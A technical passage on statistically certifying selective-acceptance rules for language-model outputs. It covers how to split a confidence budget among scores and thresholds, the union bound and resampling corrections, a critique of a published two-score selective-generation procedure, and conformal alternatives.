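| 2 | 2.5% | 72 | 36 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 80 | 35 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 104 | 32 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 149 | 28 | 2.76 |
| 588 | 0.0085% | 183 | 25 | 3.42 |
| 2,600 | 0.0019% | 212 | 23 | 3.98 |

Each doubling of the number of candidate scores raises the number of error-free outputs required for each score by 13 or 14. Unequal shares of the failure budget lower the requirement for one score and raise it for the other. With shares of 0.04 and 0.01, the first score needs 63 outputs, only four more than if it were the sole candidate, while the second needs 90. These figures count only accepted outputs, so if a rule accepts 40% of outputs, the designer must label about 180 to get 72 accepted ones.

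A good rule will often fail at the minimum size. If its true error is 3%, the chance of no errors in 59 accepted outputs is 17%, and in 72 it is 11%. For the sample size that gives a chosen power, Witte, Elston and Cardon (2000), in *On the Relative Sample Size Required for Multiple Comparisons*, use the normal approximation

n = (z(δ/K) + z(β))² / d²,

where z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability x, β is the chance that a good rule fails, and d is the difference to detect relative to the spread of the data. For 80% power, z(β) is 0.84 whatever K is, so only the first term grows. Two candidates need 27% more data than one, ten need 89% more and a hundred need 176% more. For 100,000 candidates, Witte and colleagues report a factor of 5.6, although their formula gives 5.3. A designer who wants 95% power needs more data overall, but the proportional increase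 for 100 candidates falls to about 125%.

The formula assumes that d is the same for every candidate. Witte and colleagues warn that differences in d may matter more than the number of tests, and an example with selective error shows this. With a limit of 5% and 80% power, a rule with a true error of 3% needs about 630 accepted outputs if it is the only candidate, 810 if it is one of two and 1,850 if it is one of a hundred. A rule with a true error of 4% needs about 2,740 even as the only candidate. Moving the true error one percentage point closer to the limit therefore increases the number of accepted outputs needed per candidate more than testing 100 candidates instead of one.

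### From a wider margin to fewer accepted outputs

A designer who cannot collect more labels has to choose a stricter threshold, which lowers the error rate but accepts fewer outputs. With fewer accepted outputs, the margin widens again, so the threshold has to be stricter still.

Suppose that accepting the best-scoring share a of outputs gives a selective error of a²/10. Accepting everything then gives 10% errors, and accepting 71% gives exactly 5%. The designer knows this curve roughly from pilot data, has N labelled outputs for calibration, and picks the loosest threshold that passes when the number of errors is what the curve predicts. In the normal approximation, this is the largest a for which

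a²/10 + z(δ/K) · √(ε(1 − ε) / (N·a)) ≤ ε.

With 2,000 labels and one candidate, the threshold accepts 63.2% of outputs. The true error there is 3.99% and the margin is 1.01 points.

With 100 candidates, the margin at that same threshold doubles to 2.02 points, so the error has to fall to 2.98%, which means accepting only 54.6% of outputs. Accepting fewer outputs raises the margin to 2.17 points, so the threshold must move again, and the acceptance rate settles at 52.9%. A designer with one candidate and 500 labels would reach the same rate, because doubling z has the same effect on the margin as losing three quarters of the labels. This fourfold difference in labels is larger than the factor of 2.76 in the table because a rule chosen this way passes only about half the time, and the designer uses no extra labels to raise its power.

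### When a second score repays its share

Suppose the designer divides δ equally between a rule that uses only the first score and a rule that also uses a second score. If the second score is useless, the system falls back on the first rule, which now has to pass at 2.5%. The table shows the effect on the same curve. Its last column shows how many of the accepted errors the second score must remove for the combined rule to match the original acceptance rate.

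| Labelled outputs | Accepted, one candidate | Accepted, half of δ | Errors to remove to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.9% | 47.1% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 63.2% | 61.5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 67.6% | 66.9% | 2% |

With 2,000 labels, for example, the margin at 63.2% acceptance grows from 1.01 to 1.20 percentage points. The combined rule must therefore have a true error of 3.80% at that acceptance rate, compared with 3.99% for the first score alone. For any curve, with ε and δ at 5% and n accepted calibration outputs, the error rate must fall by about 0.069/√n, which is 0.2 percentage points for 1,000 accepted outputs and 0.7 points for 100.

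The designer seldom knows in advance whether the second score will help. Suppose that with 2,000 labels, a successful combined rule would accept 66% of outputs, a gain of 2.8 points, while an unsuccessful one would lower the acceptance rate by 1.7 points. Dividing δ then raises the expected acceptance rate if the chance of success is above 1.7/(1.7 + 2.8), or 38%.

On a small calibration set, dividing δ can reduce acceptance to zero. Suppose there are 100 labelled outputs and two candidate rules, each a threshold on one score. The first rule accepts 65 outputs and the second accepts 70, all without errors. If the first rule is the only candidate, its p-value of 3.6% is below δ = 5%, so it passes and the system accepts about 65% of outputs. If δ is divided equally between the two rules, each needs a p-value of at most 2.5%, which takes 72 accepted outputs without an error. The p-values are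 3.6% and 2.8%, so neither rule passes and the system releases nothing, even though the added rule had the lower p-value. Shares of 4% for the first rule and 1% for the second would have let the first rule pass.

### Measured losses when selecting patients

The loss from correcting for a search also varies widely in real data. Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*, selected patients with advanced lung cancer who were unlikely to have an adverse event within a given number of months. The score was a model's estimated survival probability, and the target was for at most 10% of the selected patients to have the event. They tried 200 thresholds on 1,000 calibration patients with δ at 10%, then applied the chosen threshold to 1,000 other patients. Their first method tested every threshold at the full δ without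 correction. The second ran two fixed sequences at δ/2 each, and the third used simultaneous bounds that hold for all thresholds at once. The table gives the average number of patients selected over 100 random splits.

| Horizon | No correction | Fixed sequences | Simultaneous bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 788 | 740 | 705 |
| 3 months | 446 | 346 | 195 |
| 6 months | 76 | 17 | 9 |

At two months, most patients were at low risk, and the simultaneous bounds reduced the number of selections by about a tenth, compared with more than half at three months. More patients have an event over a longer period, so the selected group's error rate is closer to the limit and the same margin removes a larger share of the group.

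The uncorrected method is unsafe. In simulated data built from the same patients' records, it exceeded the 10% limit in about 19% of cases at three months, almost twice δ, while both corrected methods stayed within δ. As the calibration set shrank in these simulations, the number of patients selected fell most with fixed sequences, because one noisy threshold early in the sequence ends the search. Fixed sequences eventually selected fewer patients than the simultaneous bounds.

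### What overlapping scores waste

The union bound adds up the chances that each bad candidate passes, so it counts twice the cases where two pass together. If two tests always gave the same result, running each at 2.5% would use only half of a 5% budget.

With two scores, a method that accounts for overlap can save only a little. At best, it could test both at the full δ, which would reduce the margin to that of a single test. This would remove the increase that the second candidate caused, which is 11% by the Chernoff formula and 19% by the normal approximation. The full saving is possible only when the two tests are identical, in which case the second score is redundant.

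Partial overlap recovers less of the loss from dividing δ. Suppose two rules each accept n calibration outputs and share s of them. If the shared outputs have the same error rate as the rest, the correlation between the two error counts is s/n. With normal test statistics and δ at 5%, each test could run at 2.8% instead of 2.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and at 3.2% if it is 0.8.

For useful scores, the correlation is usually lower than the overlap suggests. Outputs that both scores rate highly tend to be the safest, and most errors are among those that only one rule accepts. If two rules each have a 5% error rate and share 80% of their accepted outputs, but only 2% of the shared outputs are wrong, the correlation is about 0.35.

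Overlap also has a disadvantage, because two similar rules are likely to fail on the same calibration set. In *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons in the analysis and sample size*, Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019) calculated sample sizes for clinical trials that measure two outcomes and test each at half the budget. When the treatment had the same small effect on both outcomes, a 90% chance of detecting at least one effect took 402 patients per group at a correlation of 0.2 and 522 at 0.8. A designer would therefore do better with a second score that makes different mistakes from the first, even though the union bound is then nearly exact and leaves almost none of the budget to recover.

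### Resampling methods

Tests of neighbouring thresholds in a long list overlap far more than tests of two scores do, so a correction that measures the overlap can help. Westfall and Young proposed the best-known method in 1993. It shuffles the data many times in a way that removes any real effect, and each time records the largest test statistic among all the candidates. The cutoff for every test is the value that this maximum exceeds in only a fraction δ of the shuffles. If the tests tend to move together, their maximum is seldom much larger than any one of them, and the cutoff is lower than the union bound requires.

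In the tutorial *Multiple testing* (2026), the maximum method found 74 effects and Holm's rule found 53 on the same data, in which the tests were strongly dependent. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011) prove that the Westfall–Young method has the best possible power as the number of tests grows, for a broad class of problems in which tests are dependent within blocks and few effects are real.

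Shuffling suits comparisons between two groups, such as treated and untreated patients. An acceptance rule has no second group to exchange labels with, so the designer needs another way to simulate chance. For their simultaneous bounds, Sesia and Svetnik used the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap. Without the adjustments they make for patients who leave the study early, it would work on acceptance rules as follows:

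1. For each rule, take every output it accepts and subtract the rule's observed error rate from 1 if the output is wrong, or from 0 if it is right.
2. Draw one random normal number for each calibration output, and multiply that output's value by it in every rule that accepts the output.
3. Add up the products for each rule, divide by the rule's estimated standard error, and record the most extreme result among the rules.
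4. Repeat about 1,000 times and use the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded values in place of z(δ/K).

Rules that accept the same outputs use the same random numbers, so their simulated errors rise and fall together.

The drawback of the bootstrap is a weaker guarantee. It is accurate only in large samples, while the binomial test with the union bound is valid for any number of outputs. Sesia and Svetnik switch to a different bound when a threshold selects fewer than 15 patients. Romano and Wolf (2003), in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods For Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, aim to remove a restrictive assumption that Westfall and Young needed about the dependence between tests. Arlot, Blanchard and Roquain (2010), in *Some Nonasymptotic Results on Resampling in High Dimension, II*, obtain guarantees for finite samples, but for normally distributed data, and right-or-wrong labels are not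 normally distributed. Under a strict error limit, a passing rule may have only a few errors, and a normal approximation is least reliable when errors are few.

With few candidates, much of the apparent gain from resampling comes from testing step by step, which Holm's rule also does. In simulated trials with two outcomes at a correlation of 0.8, Vickerstaff and colleagues found that equal shares detected the effect on a given outcome 71.3% of the time, Holm's rule 75.6%, and a step-by-step resampling method 77.2%. Measuring the correlation therefore added 1.6 points over Holm's rule. With four outcomes it added 3.8 points. When some outcomes were missing, the resampling method had the lowest chance of detecting any effect, because the software discarded every patient with an incomplete record. The same could happen in a system that does not compute every score for every output.

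### Corrections for combining conformal scores

*Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compared two corrections on systems that, like TRAQ, return a set of possible answers. The set must include an acceptable answer for a chosen share of questions. Each score gives every possible answer a p-value, which is low if the answer looks unlike the correct answers in the calibration data. The system combines an answer's p-values into one and drops the answer if the result is at most the tolerated error, which is 10% for a 90% target. The scores therefore share the tolerated error, as TRAQ's two parts do, rather than δ.

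The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest of the m p-values by m. The Simes correction sorts them, multiplies the i-th smallest by m/i, and takes the lowest result. For an answer with p-values of 0.06 and 0.08 and a 10% limit, Bonferroni gives 0.12 and keeps the answer, while Simes gives 0.08 and drops it. The Simes result is never higher than the Bonferroni result, so Simes never returns a larger set, but its guarantee requires a form of positive dependence between the scores.

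Fisch and colleagues tested the Simes and Bonferroni corrections on validation data for three tasks. Bonferroni met its target on all three. Simes met its target on answering questions using Wikipedia and finding evidence for factual claims, but not on screening molecules for drug discovery, probably because the scores lacked the required dependence. Using no correction broke the guarantee.

The main aim was to save computing by using a quickly computed score to remove poor answers before computing a slower one, and the effect on set size varied. In drug screening, where the target was to include a suitable molecule 90% of the time, a neural network's score alone returned 84.1 molecules on average. Adding a simpler model's score, with the Bonferroni correction, raised this to 147.8. The larger sets included a suitable molecule 91% of the time, so the correction can have been only slightly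 too conservative. The sets grew mainly because half of the tolerated error went to a weaker score.

On SQuAD 2.0, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a given paragraph, Fisch and colleagues combined three scores. Two rated where an answer starts and where it ends, and the third rated the answer as a whole. At a 95% target, the sets of accepted answers averaged 2.45, compared with 3.14 for a single score. Dividing the error budget three ways leaves each score a smaller share than dividing it in two, but these scores caught enough of each other's mistakes to make up for it.

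## A published two-score procedure for language models, step by step

*Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a calibration procedure that divides the failure budget δ among two scores and a long list of thresholds. The procedure chooses among three rules for a question-answering system: accept an answer if its first score passes a threshold, if its second score does, or if both do. The paper was a spotlight at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference.

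The first score is the probability the language model assigns to its own answer. The second is a self-consistency score, which is another model's estimate of how well several more sampled answers agree with the original.

### Judging answers by entailment

A program that looks for an exact match would reject "Tom Felton" as the actor who plays Draco Malfoy if the reference answer is "Thomas Andrew Felton", even though both name the same person. Lee and colleagues instead use textual entailment, in which one sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. They count an answer as correct if it entails the reference answer, written as a full sentence, so an answer may say more than the reference but not less.

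They hand-labelled 4,595 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo and 7,374 from Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The labels were sometimes more lenient than the definition. For example, the paper lists "2008" as a correct answer to a question about when a film came out, although the reference answer is 25 December 2008 and the year does not entail the full date. The certified error rate therefore depends on how the annotators applied the definition.

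### Pseudo-labels with a bounded error

Labelling by hand is slow, so the procedure also uses unlabelled answers, each of which still has a reference answer. A language model trained to recognise entailment estimates the probability that the answer contradicts the reference, and 1 minus this probability is the entailment score. Answers whose score reaches a cut-off get the pseudo-label "right", and the others get "wrong".

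Some pseudo-labels are incorrect, but labelled answers show how often. Among accepted answers,

true error rate = (share pseudo-labelled wrong) + (share wrong but pseudo-labelled right) − (share right but pseudo-labelled wrong).

Suppose the system accepts 1,000 answers and 180 of them get the pseudo-label "wrong". If 50 of those 180 are actually right and 20 of the other 820 are wrong, the true number of errors is 180 − 50 + 20, or 150.

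The procedure bounds each of the three terms:

1. The unlabelled answers give a binomial upper bound on the share pseudo-labelled wrong.
2. The labelled answers set the cut-off. The procedure looks for the lowest cut-off at which the upper bound on wrong answers pseudo-labelled right is within a chosen tolerance.
3. The labelled answers also give a lower bound on right answers pseudo-labelled wrong, because this term is subtracted.

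A small tolerance forces a high cut-off, which makes more answers look wrong. The procedure tries five tolerances and keeps the one with the lowest total bound.

The search for the cut-off needs no correction for the number of cut-offs tested. Raising the cut-off can only reduce the number of wrong answers that pass, and that number is always counted out of the same total, so if one cut-off fails the test, every lower one fails too. The search therefore finds the same cut-off as fixed-sequence testing would.

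The third bound is less well justified because its proof treats the cut-off as fixed, even though the cut-off was set using the same labelled answers as the bound. Setting the cut-off on one part of the labelled answers and counting on another would avoid the problem.

The procedure then averages two bounds on the selective error, one from the labelled answers alone and one from the pseudo-labels. The weights are upper bounds on the labelled and unlabelled shares of the accepted answers. With 2,757 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled answers, the pseudo-label bound gets about 78% of the weight.

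This average is unnecessary. Lee and colleagues assume that answers are chosen for labeling purely at random, so both bounds apply to the same error rate, and dividing δ already ensures that both hold at once. The smaller bound is therefore valid by itself, and it never exceeds the average because the weights add up to at least 1.

### Where the confidence budget goes

For GPT-3.5, Lee and colleagues set δ at 2%. They reserve 0.001% for the weights and split the rest evenly between the error counts and the mistakes of the pseudo-labels, about 1% each. They then divide each half equally among the three rules.

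To find a threshold on one score, the procedure sorts the 12,757 labelled and unlabelled answers by that score and runs the halving search of Geifman and El-Yaniv. The number of tests in the search is the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers, rounded up, which is 14 here. These tests split their rule's share of the failure budget equally. For the rule that requires both scores, the procedure runs a full search on the second score for every threshold it visits on the first, which makes 14², or 196, tests. Each rule gets a third of the budget, so each test of a threshold on one score gets 1/42 of the budget, and each test of a pair of thresholds gets 1/588.

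Each test involves several bounds, which divide the budget again. The table follows one of the 1% halves.

| Step | One score | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Half of δ | 1% | 1% |
| Share of one rule | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Share of one threshold or pair | 0.024% | 0.0017% |
| Error bound from labelled answers | 0.012% | 0.00085% |
| Each bound behind the pseudo-labels | 0.0012% | 0.000085% |

The level in the last row is a twentieth of the share above the labelled bound. The printed algorithm halves this share, divides it among the five tolerances, and halves it again. The proof requires only one of these halvings, so the bounds together use about 1.25% of the 2% budget and leave the rest unused. The loss is small, because doubling the level of a bound this strict narrows its margin by less than 4%.

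Dividing the failure budget δ among the rules has a larger effect. By the Chernoff formula, the margin in the labelled-data bound is about 7% wider for a one-score rule inside the procedure, and 21% wider for a pair of thresholds, than for a one-score search that uses all of δ. The normal approximation gives 9% and 27%. If a rule accepts 2,000 labelled answers and the error limit is 25%, the margins are about 3.3 percentage points for the search run alone, 3.6 for the one-score rule and 4.2 for the pair. The pair can therefore pass only if its observed error is at most about 20.8%, while a single score calibrated alone could pass at 21.7%.

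### What the experiments found

Lee and colleagues used 80% of the labelled answers for calibration and the rest for testing. The procedures with pseudo-labels used three quarters of the calibration labels, plus 10,000 unlabelled answers. The table gives the share of test answers accepted. The last column covers a simpler method that calibrates one score on all the calibration labels and uses no pseudo-labels.

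| Model and questions | Error limit | Answer probability alone | Self-consistency alone | Combined procedure | Better score, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 25% | not certified | 77.7% | 73.3% | 86.0% |
| Alpaca-7B, Natural Questions | 25% | not certified | 32.0% | 31.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD | 15% | 86.1% | 21.6% | 85.0% | 89.6% |

In all three cases, the combined procedure accepted fewer answers than the better score alone. The difference was 4.4 points for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, 0.3 for Alpaca-7B and 1.1 on SQuAD. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that requiring both scores raises acceptance. The published tables do not show which of the three rules the procedure chose.

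With two scores, the designer does not have to know which is better. Self-consistency was far better on Natural Questions and far worse on SQuAD, with the same language model. A designer who chose self-consistency for SQuAD because of the Natural Questions result would have accepted 21.6% of answers instead of about 85%. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, if an uncertified system accepts nothing, using one score gives higher expected acceptance than using both only when the designer is more than 94% sure of picking the right one. For SQuAD the figure is 98%.

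This benefit does not depend on the pseudo-labels, which seem to have done harm. The labels-only method accepted 86.0% with the better score, while the combined procedure accepted 73.3%. Giving the labels-only method a quarter fewer labels would have widened its margin of error by less than half a percentage point, which is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 12 points. Lee and colleagues instead compare the 73.3% with 75.4%, the labels-only method's average over the two scores, and conclude that pseudo-labels are effective because the combined procedure needed fewer human labels.

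Answer probability also failed on GPT-3.5 more because of the bound than because of the score. When the search could not certify a threshold, it returned the one with the lowest error bound. That threshold accepted 28.3% of test answers with an observed error of 6.1%, far below the 25% limit. The labels-only method certified the same score in all 100 random splits and accepted about 65% of answers in the main comparison. A designer could still choose between scores without using the pseudo-labels.

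The combined procedure's test error was 15.9% for GPT-3.5 and 6.9% for Alpaca-7B, well below the 25% limit set for both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are not very close to the limit, especially for Alpaca-7B, and suggest that a tighter bound may be needed.

### Choosing among the certified rules

When more than one of the three rules passes, the procedure deploys the one with the largest error bound. This is meant to leave little of the tolerated error unused, since the largest bound is the closest to the limit. But a bound can also be large because the rule accepts few answers.

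Suppose the search on one score accepts 2,000 labelled answers with 400 errors, and the search on the other accepts 1,000 with 190 errors. The labelled-data bound alone, at the level in the table, gives upper bounds on the error rate of about 23.5% and 23.9%, so both rules meet a 25% limit. The procedure would deploy the second rule because its bound is larger, and the system would answer half as many questions as it would with the first.

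The designer can choose the certified rule that accepts the most calibration answers. The proof is meant to cover all three rules at once, so this choice uses no additional confidence budget. Counting accepted answers doesn't require labels, so the 10,000 unlabelled answers make the comparison more precise.

The one-score algorithm has a related error. As printed, it reports success if any threshold passed, but it returns the last threshold it tested, which may have failed. That threshold will usually be close to one that passed, but a program should store and return the loosest passing threshold.

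### Thresholds that the search could have visited

The larger problem is that the proof applies the union bound to the thresholds the search visits, even though those thresholds depend on the calibration labels.

For example, a search over three thresholds (strict, middle and loose) tests the middle one first. If that passes, it tests the loose one, and if it fails, it tests the strict one. The search always makes two tests, so each runs at δ/2. The proof adds two error probabilities of δ/2 to get δ, which would be correct if the search always tested the same two thresholds. But the second threshold depends on the calibration set, so the union bound has to include all three thresholds that the search could reach, which gives 1.5δ.

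With only three thresholds, a different argument still limits the chance of certifying a bad one to δ. If the middle threshold is bad, a false certificate requires either that it passes by luck, or that it fails and the strict one passes by luck. If the middle threshold is good, a false certificate requires the loose or the strict one to be bad and pass by luck. Each case involves at most two lucky events, each with a probability of at most δ/2.

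This argument does not extend to seven thresholds, numbered from 1 (strictest) to 7 (loosest). The search makes three tests at δ/3 each, starting with threshold 4, continuing with 2 or 6, and ending on an odd-numbered one. If 1, 3, 5 and 7 are bad and the others are good, any of the four bad thresholds could be the last one tested. Each could pass by luck with a probability of up to δ/3, and these probabilities add up to as much as 4δ/3, which exceeds δ. With 14 tests, the same pattern gives 8,192 bad thresholds at δ/14 each, and the sum is too large for the union bound to be useful.

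These sums are worst cases, which require an error rate that goes up and down as the threshold loosens. If the error rate only rises, the chance of a false certificate stays within δ. If it goes up and down, the chance exceeds δ only if the labels that let a bad threshold pass also tend to lead the search to it. In the 100 random splits that Lee and colleagues tested, the test error stayed below the limit as often as they had promised. There is no evidence yet that the gap in the proof has caused a failure in practice.

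Lee and colleagues prove that the error rate cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter, but only for a perfectly calibrated score, meaning that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time. They introduce a second score because such calibration is hard to achieve. The assumption that stricter thresholds never raise the error rate is even harder to defend for pairs of thresholds, since requiring answers to pass a second threshold can raise it. The two-score search runs 196 tests, but it chooses them from about 163 million possible pairs.

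This proof seems to have no published critique or correction, and others still use the same search. For example, Jürgens and colleagues searched thresholds on 8,778 calibration spectra with 14 tests at δ/14 each.

### Repairing the search

The simplest repair is to fix the thresholds in advance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026), a paper on measuring how much a system reveals about the data behind it, states that the grid of thresholds must not depend on the data. *ShiftGuard* meets this condition with a fixed list of 315 rules, each with a failure budget of 0.05/315. The budget doesn't need to be divided again between its two error limits, because the same upper bounds are used for both.

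This repair would not change any level in the table for Lee and colleagues' procedure. The designer would fix 14 thresholds on each score and test all of them, along with all 196 pairs. Each threshold would still get 1/42 of δ and each pair 1/588, and the union bound would now cover every rule the procedure could choose.

The drawback is a coarser choice of threshold. If the 14 thresholds are evenly spaced by acceptance rate, neighbours are about seven percentage points apart, so the best of them may accept several points less than the best possible threshold. If data from an earlier version of the system suggests that the right acceptance rate is between 50% and 90%, placing all 14 thresholds in that range reduces the spacing to about three points.

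A designer who wants a finer search can divide δ among all the candidate thresholds. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) divides δ by n, the number of calibration outputs, since each output's score could serve as the threshold. For the 12,757 answers in the GPT-3.5 experiment, the Chernoff formula then gives a margin about 32% wider than the published one for a single score. Covering all 163 million pairs of thresholds would make the margin for two scores about 47% wider.

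Fixed-sequence testing largely avoids this problem. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses one set of labels to order the thresholds and a fresh set to test them. If a system has J parts that each need a certificate, each part gets δ/J, with no further division among its thresholds.

If this approach were applied here, each of the three rules would get δ/3, and every threshold on a single score would be tested at 14 times its published level. If the designer also chose one path through the pairs in advance, every pair on it would be tested at 196 times its published level, and the Chernoff formula would give a labelled-data margin about 26% narrower. The path would have to be a good one, because an early failure ends the search.

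To keep the halving search, a designer can run it on half of the labelled answers, then test the single rule it selects on the other half at the full δ. The guarantee then follows from the ordinary binomial bound, however the search chose the rule. By the Chernoff formula, the margin on half of the labels is about 5% narrower than the published margin for pairs on all of them. Bourigault and colleagues say their version of this guarantee depends on keeping the two sets strictly separate. Their alternative, a fixed grid with a union bound, certified no rule in any of 20 random partitions of the data.

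The graph method for moving budget also works for pairs of thresholds. *BalanceRAG* (2026) calibrates a system that either answers a question directly or looks up documents first. It arranges the pairs on a fixed lattice, and when a pair passes its test, its share of δ moves to neighbouring pairs.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes an approach that does not require a list of tests. It studies the rule that picks the loosest threshold meeting the limit, and bounds how much the rule's performance depends on individual calibration examples. When this dependence is small, the rule is called stable, and the threshold it picks cannot be fitted too closely to one calibration set. The resulting bound applies to selective error averaged over calibration sets, so it does not replace a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ.

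### Later work by the same group

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, adapt the method to programs written by language models. They judge a program by running it on tests. In most experiments, they generate the tests by fuzzing, which here means running a reference solution on many random inputs and recording the outputs. A program counts as correct if it would pass at least a chosen share of all such tests, for example 65%.

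The paper averages two scores, the log-probability per token and the share of some held-out tests that the program passes. It then calibrates a single threshold for the average, so it does not have to divide δ among three rules. The equal weights are arbitrary, because the pass rate lies between 0 and 1 while the log-probability has no lower limit.

With the mixed score and a 25% error limit, GPT-3.5-Turbo's error rate on one set of short programming problems fell from 49.1% to 14.5%, and the system accepted 57.6% of programs. On a second set, the error rate fell from 30.5% to 11.2%, and the system accepted 77.8%. These tests do not include the log-probability alone, so they do not show how much the second score added. The pass rate is unusually informative when the held-out tests come from a reference solution. A deployed system would not have a reference solution and would need tests written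 by people or another model.

Jeong and colleagues subtract an allowance for incorrect labels from the error limit. They reserve five percentage points for faulty programs that pass the tests, so with a 30% limit, the bound on the remaining errors must be at most 25%. For GPT-4o on a large set of programming problems, the system accepted 33.7% of programs with an error rate of 22.4%. Without the reserve, it accepted 46.3% with an error rate of 28.0%, but the guarantee no longer covered faulty programs that passed the tests.

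The five-point reserve is also vulnerable to repeated testing. To decide how many tests a program needs, the algorithm adds them one at a time and stops when the result is good enough, or after 150 tests. The proof is valid if the program is then run on the same number of fresh tests. If the original tests are reused instead, a faulty program gets many chances to pass. With a required pass rate of 65%, a program just below that rate has a 4.9% chance of passing all of the first seven tests, which is enough to be marked correct. A program that fails one of those seven can still be marked correct after 12 tests, which raises the total chance to 7.0%, and further tests raise it more.

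The threshold search is the same as before. It runs each test at δ divided by the rounded-up logarithm of the calibration size, and the proof again sums over a set of thresholds that depends on the data. Jeong and colleagues say they use the same proof techniques as the two earlier papers, so the repairs for the earlier procedure also apply to theirs.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), from the same group, covers systems that keep learning after release. "Adversarial" means future questions need not resemble past ones, and "bandit feedback" means the system gets feedback only on the action it took. A fixed calibration set cannot provide a guarantee under those conditions.

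## Ways to use several scores without dividing the budget so finely

The selective-generation procedure for GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-7B tests each pair of thresholds at 1/588 of the confidence budget δ. Five other methods avoid such small shares, but each has a drawback. Learning one combined score uses up labels, and so does Pareto Testing, which looks for a good order to test thresholds in. Bounds that hold at every threshold are looser at any single one. Optimized Conformal Selection and MultiRisk need no correction for the number of candidates, but their guarantees hold only on average over calibration sets.

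### Learning one combined score

A designer can merge several scores into one before calibration. The designer splits the labelled outputs into two parts and uses the first to fit a model that predicts from all the scores whether an output is right. This could be a logistic regression, which learns one weight per score. The predicted probability becomes the new score. The designer freezes the model, chooses a threshold using the same first part, and then runs a single binomial test on the second part at the full δ.

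If the rule passes, its selective error is within the limit ε with confidence 1 − δ, as for any rule fixed in advance. Merging more scores doesn't use more of δ.

Fitting uses labels that could otherwise go to calibration. This loss is easy to compare with the effect of dividing δ under Hoeffding's inequality, because the margin, √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), depends only on δ and the number n of accepted calibration outputs. Suppose δ is 5% and a rule would accept 1,000 calibration outputs if all the labels went to calibration. The last column gives the highest observed error that passes a 10% limit.

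| Approach | Accepted outputs tested | Margin | Highest passing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule, all labels | 1,000 | 0.039 | 6.1% |
| Learned rule, a fifth of the labels for fitting | 800 | 0.043 | 5.7% |
| δ divided between two rules | 1,000 | 0.043 | 5.7% |
| δ divided among three rules | 1,000 | 0.045 | 5.5% |

Using a fifth of the labels for fitting lowers the error rate allowed in the labelled sample about as much as dividing δ between two rules, and less than dividing it among three. The tighter binomial test gives a similar result. At a 5% limit, it allows 29 errors in 800 outputs for the learned rule and 36 in 1,000 for each of two rules, or 3.6% in both cases.

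More generally, if a share f of the labels remains for calibration, the margin matches that of K rules with equal shares of δ when

K = (1/δ)^(1/f − 1).

With δ at 5%, keeping 80% of the labels gives the same margin as dividing δ equally between about two rules, and keeping half gives the same margin as dividing it among 20. A designer with hundreds of candidate rules can therefore give up more than half of the labels and still get a narrower margin than equal shares would give.

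The fitting labels can also come from another source, such as an earlier version of the system or a public dataset. The guarantee requires only that the calibration outputs resemble future ones, so poorly matched fitting data lowers the acceptance rate without making the rule unsafe. A learned combination has the same effect if it ranks outputs worse than the best single score, as happened with some combinations fitted to small language models. The designer can compare the two on the first part of the data and, if the combination is worse, switch to the single score before calibration begins.

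### Conformal Alignment

In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) also train a predictor on one set of labels and calibrate it on another, but they replace the binomial test with a method for batches of outputs. They call an output "aligned" if it meets a criterion the user has chosen. In one application, a model writes reports on chest X-rays, and a report is aligned if it agrees with the one an expert wrote. The predictor combines several features of the output, such as measures of the model's uncertainty.

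The threshold comes from a procedure called conformal selection, which Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, describe in detail. Suppose there are n calibration outputs and m new ones. With the usual choice of score, each new output gets the p-value

p = (1 + w) / (n + 1),

where w is the number of wrong calibration outputs that score at least as high as the new one. The program sorts the new outputs by p-value and finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest is at most q·r/m, where q is the tolerated share of errors. It then releases the first r outputs. This last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, from 1995.

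For example, suppose there are 150 calibration outputs and 100 new ones, and q is 10%. The program can release 60 outputs only if the 60th-smallest p-value is at most 6%. This means at most eight wrong calibration outputs can score at least as high as the lowest-scoring output released, since 9/151 is just under 6%. Multiplying this p-value by 100 gives an estimate of about six wrong outputs among the 60, or a tenth of them.

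The guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong outputs in the released group. This limit is too weak for choosing one certified rule, but it makes sense when the system releases the whole group. It holds only on average over calibration sets and batches, and a batch with no released outputs counts as having no errors. With q at 10%, if the system released nothing in half of all batches, the share of wrong outputs in the other half could average 20%.

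The threshold also depends on the other outputs in the batch, so this method suits a hospital that processes a day's images together but not a chatbot that must decide on each answer as it comes. A designer who needs a fixed threshold and a guarantee at confidence 1 − δ can keep the trained predictor and calibrate it with the binomial test instead.

### Pareto Testing

A single learned score gives up some flexibility, because its threshold can only move one boundary up or down. Pareto Testing, the method in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, keeps the separate thresholds and uses part of the labels to decide which combinations deserve a test. For an acceptance rule with two scores, it works as follows:

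1. Split the labelled outputs into two parts. On the first, estimate the selective error and acceptance rate of every pair of thresholds.
2. Discard any pair for which another pair has both a lower error and a higher acceptance rate. The remaining pairs form the Pareto frontier.
3. Compute a p-value for each remaining pair, still on the first part, and sort the pairs from the lowest p-value to the highest.
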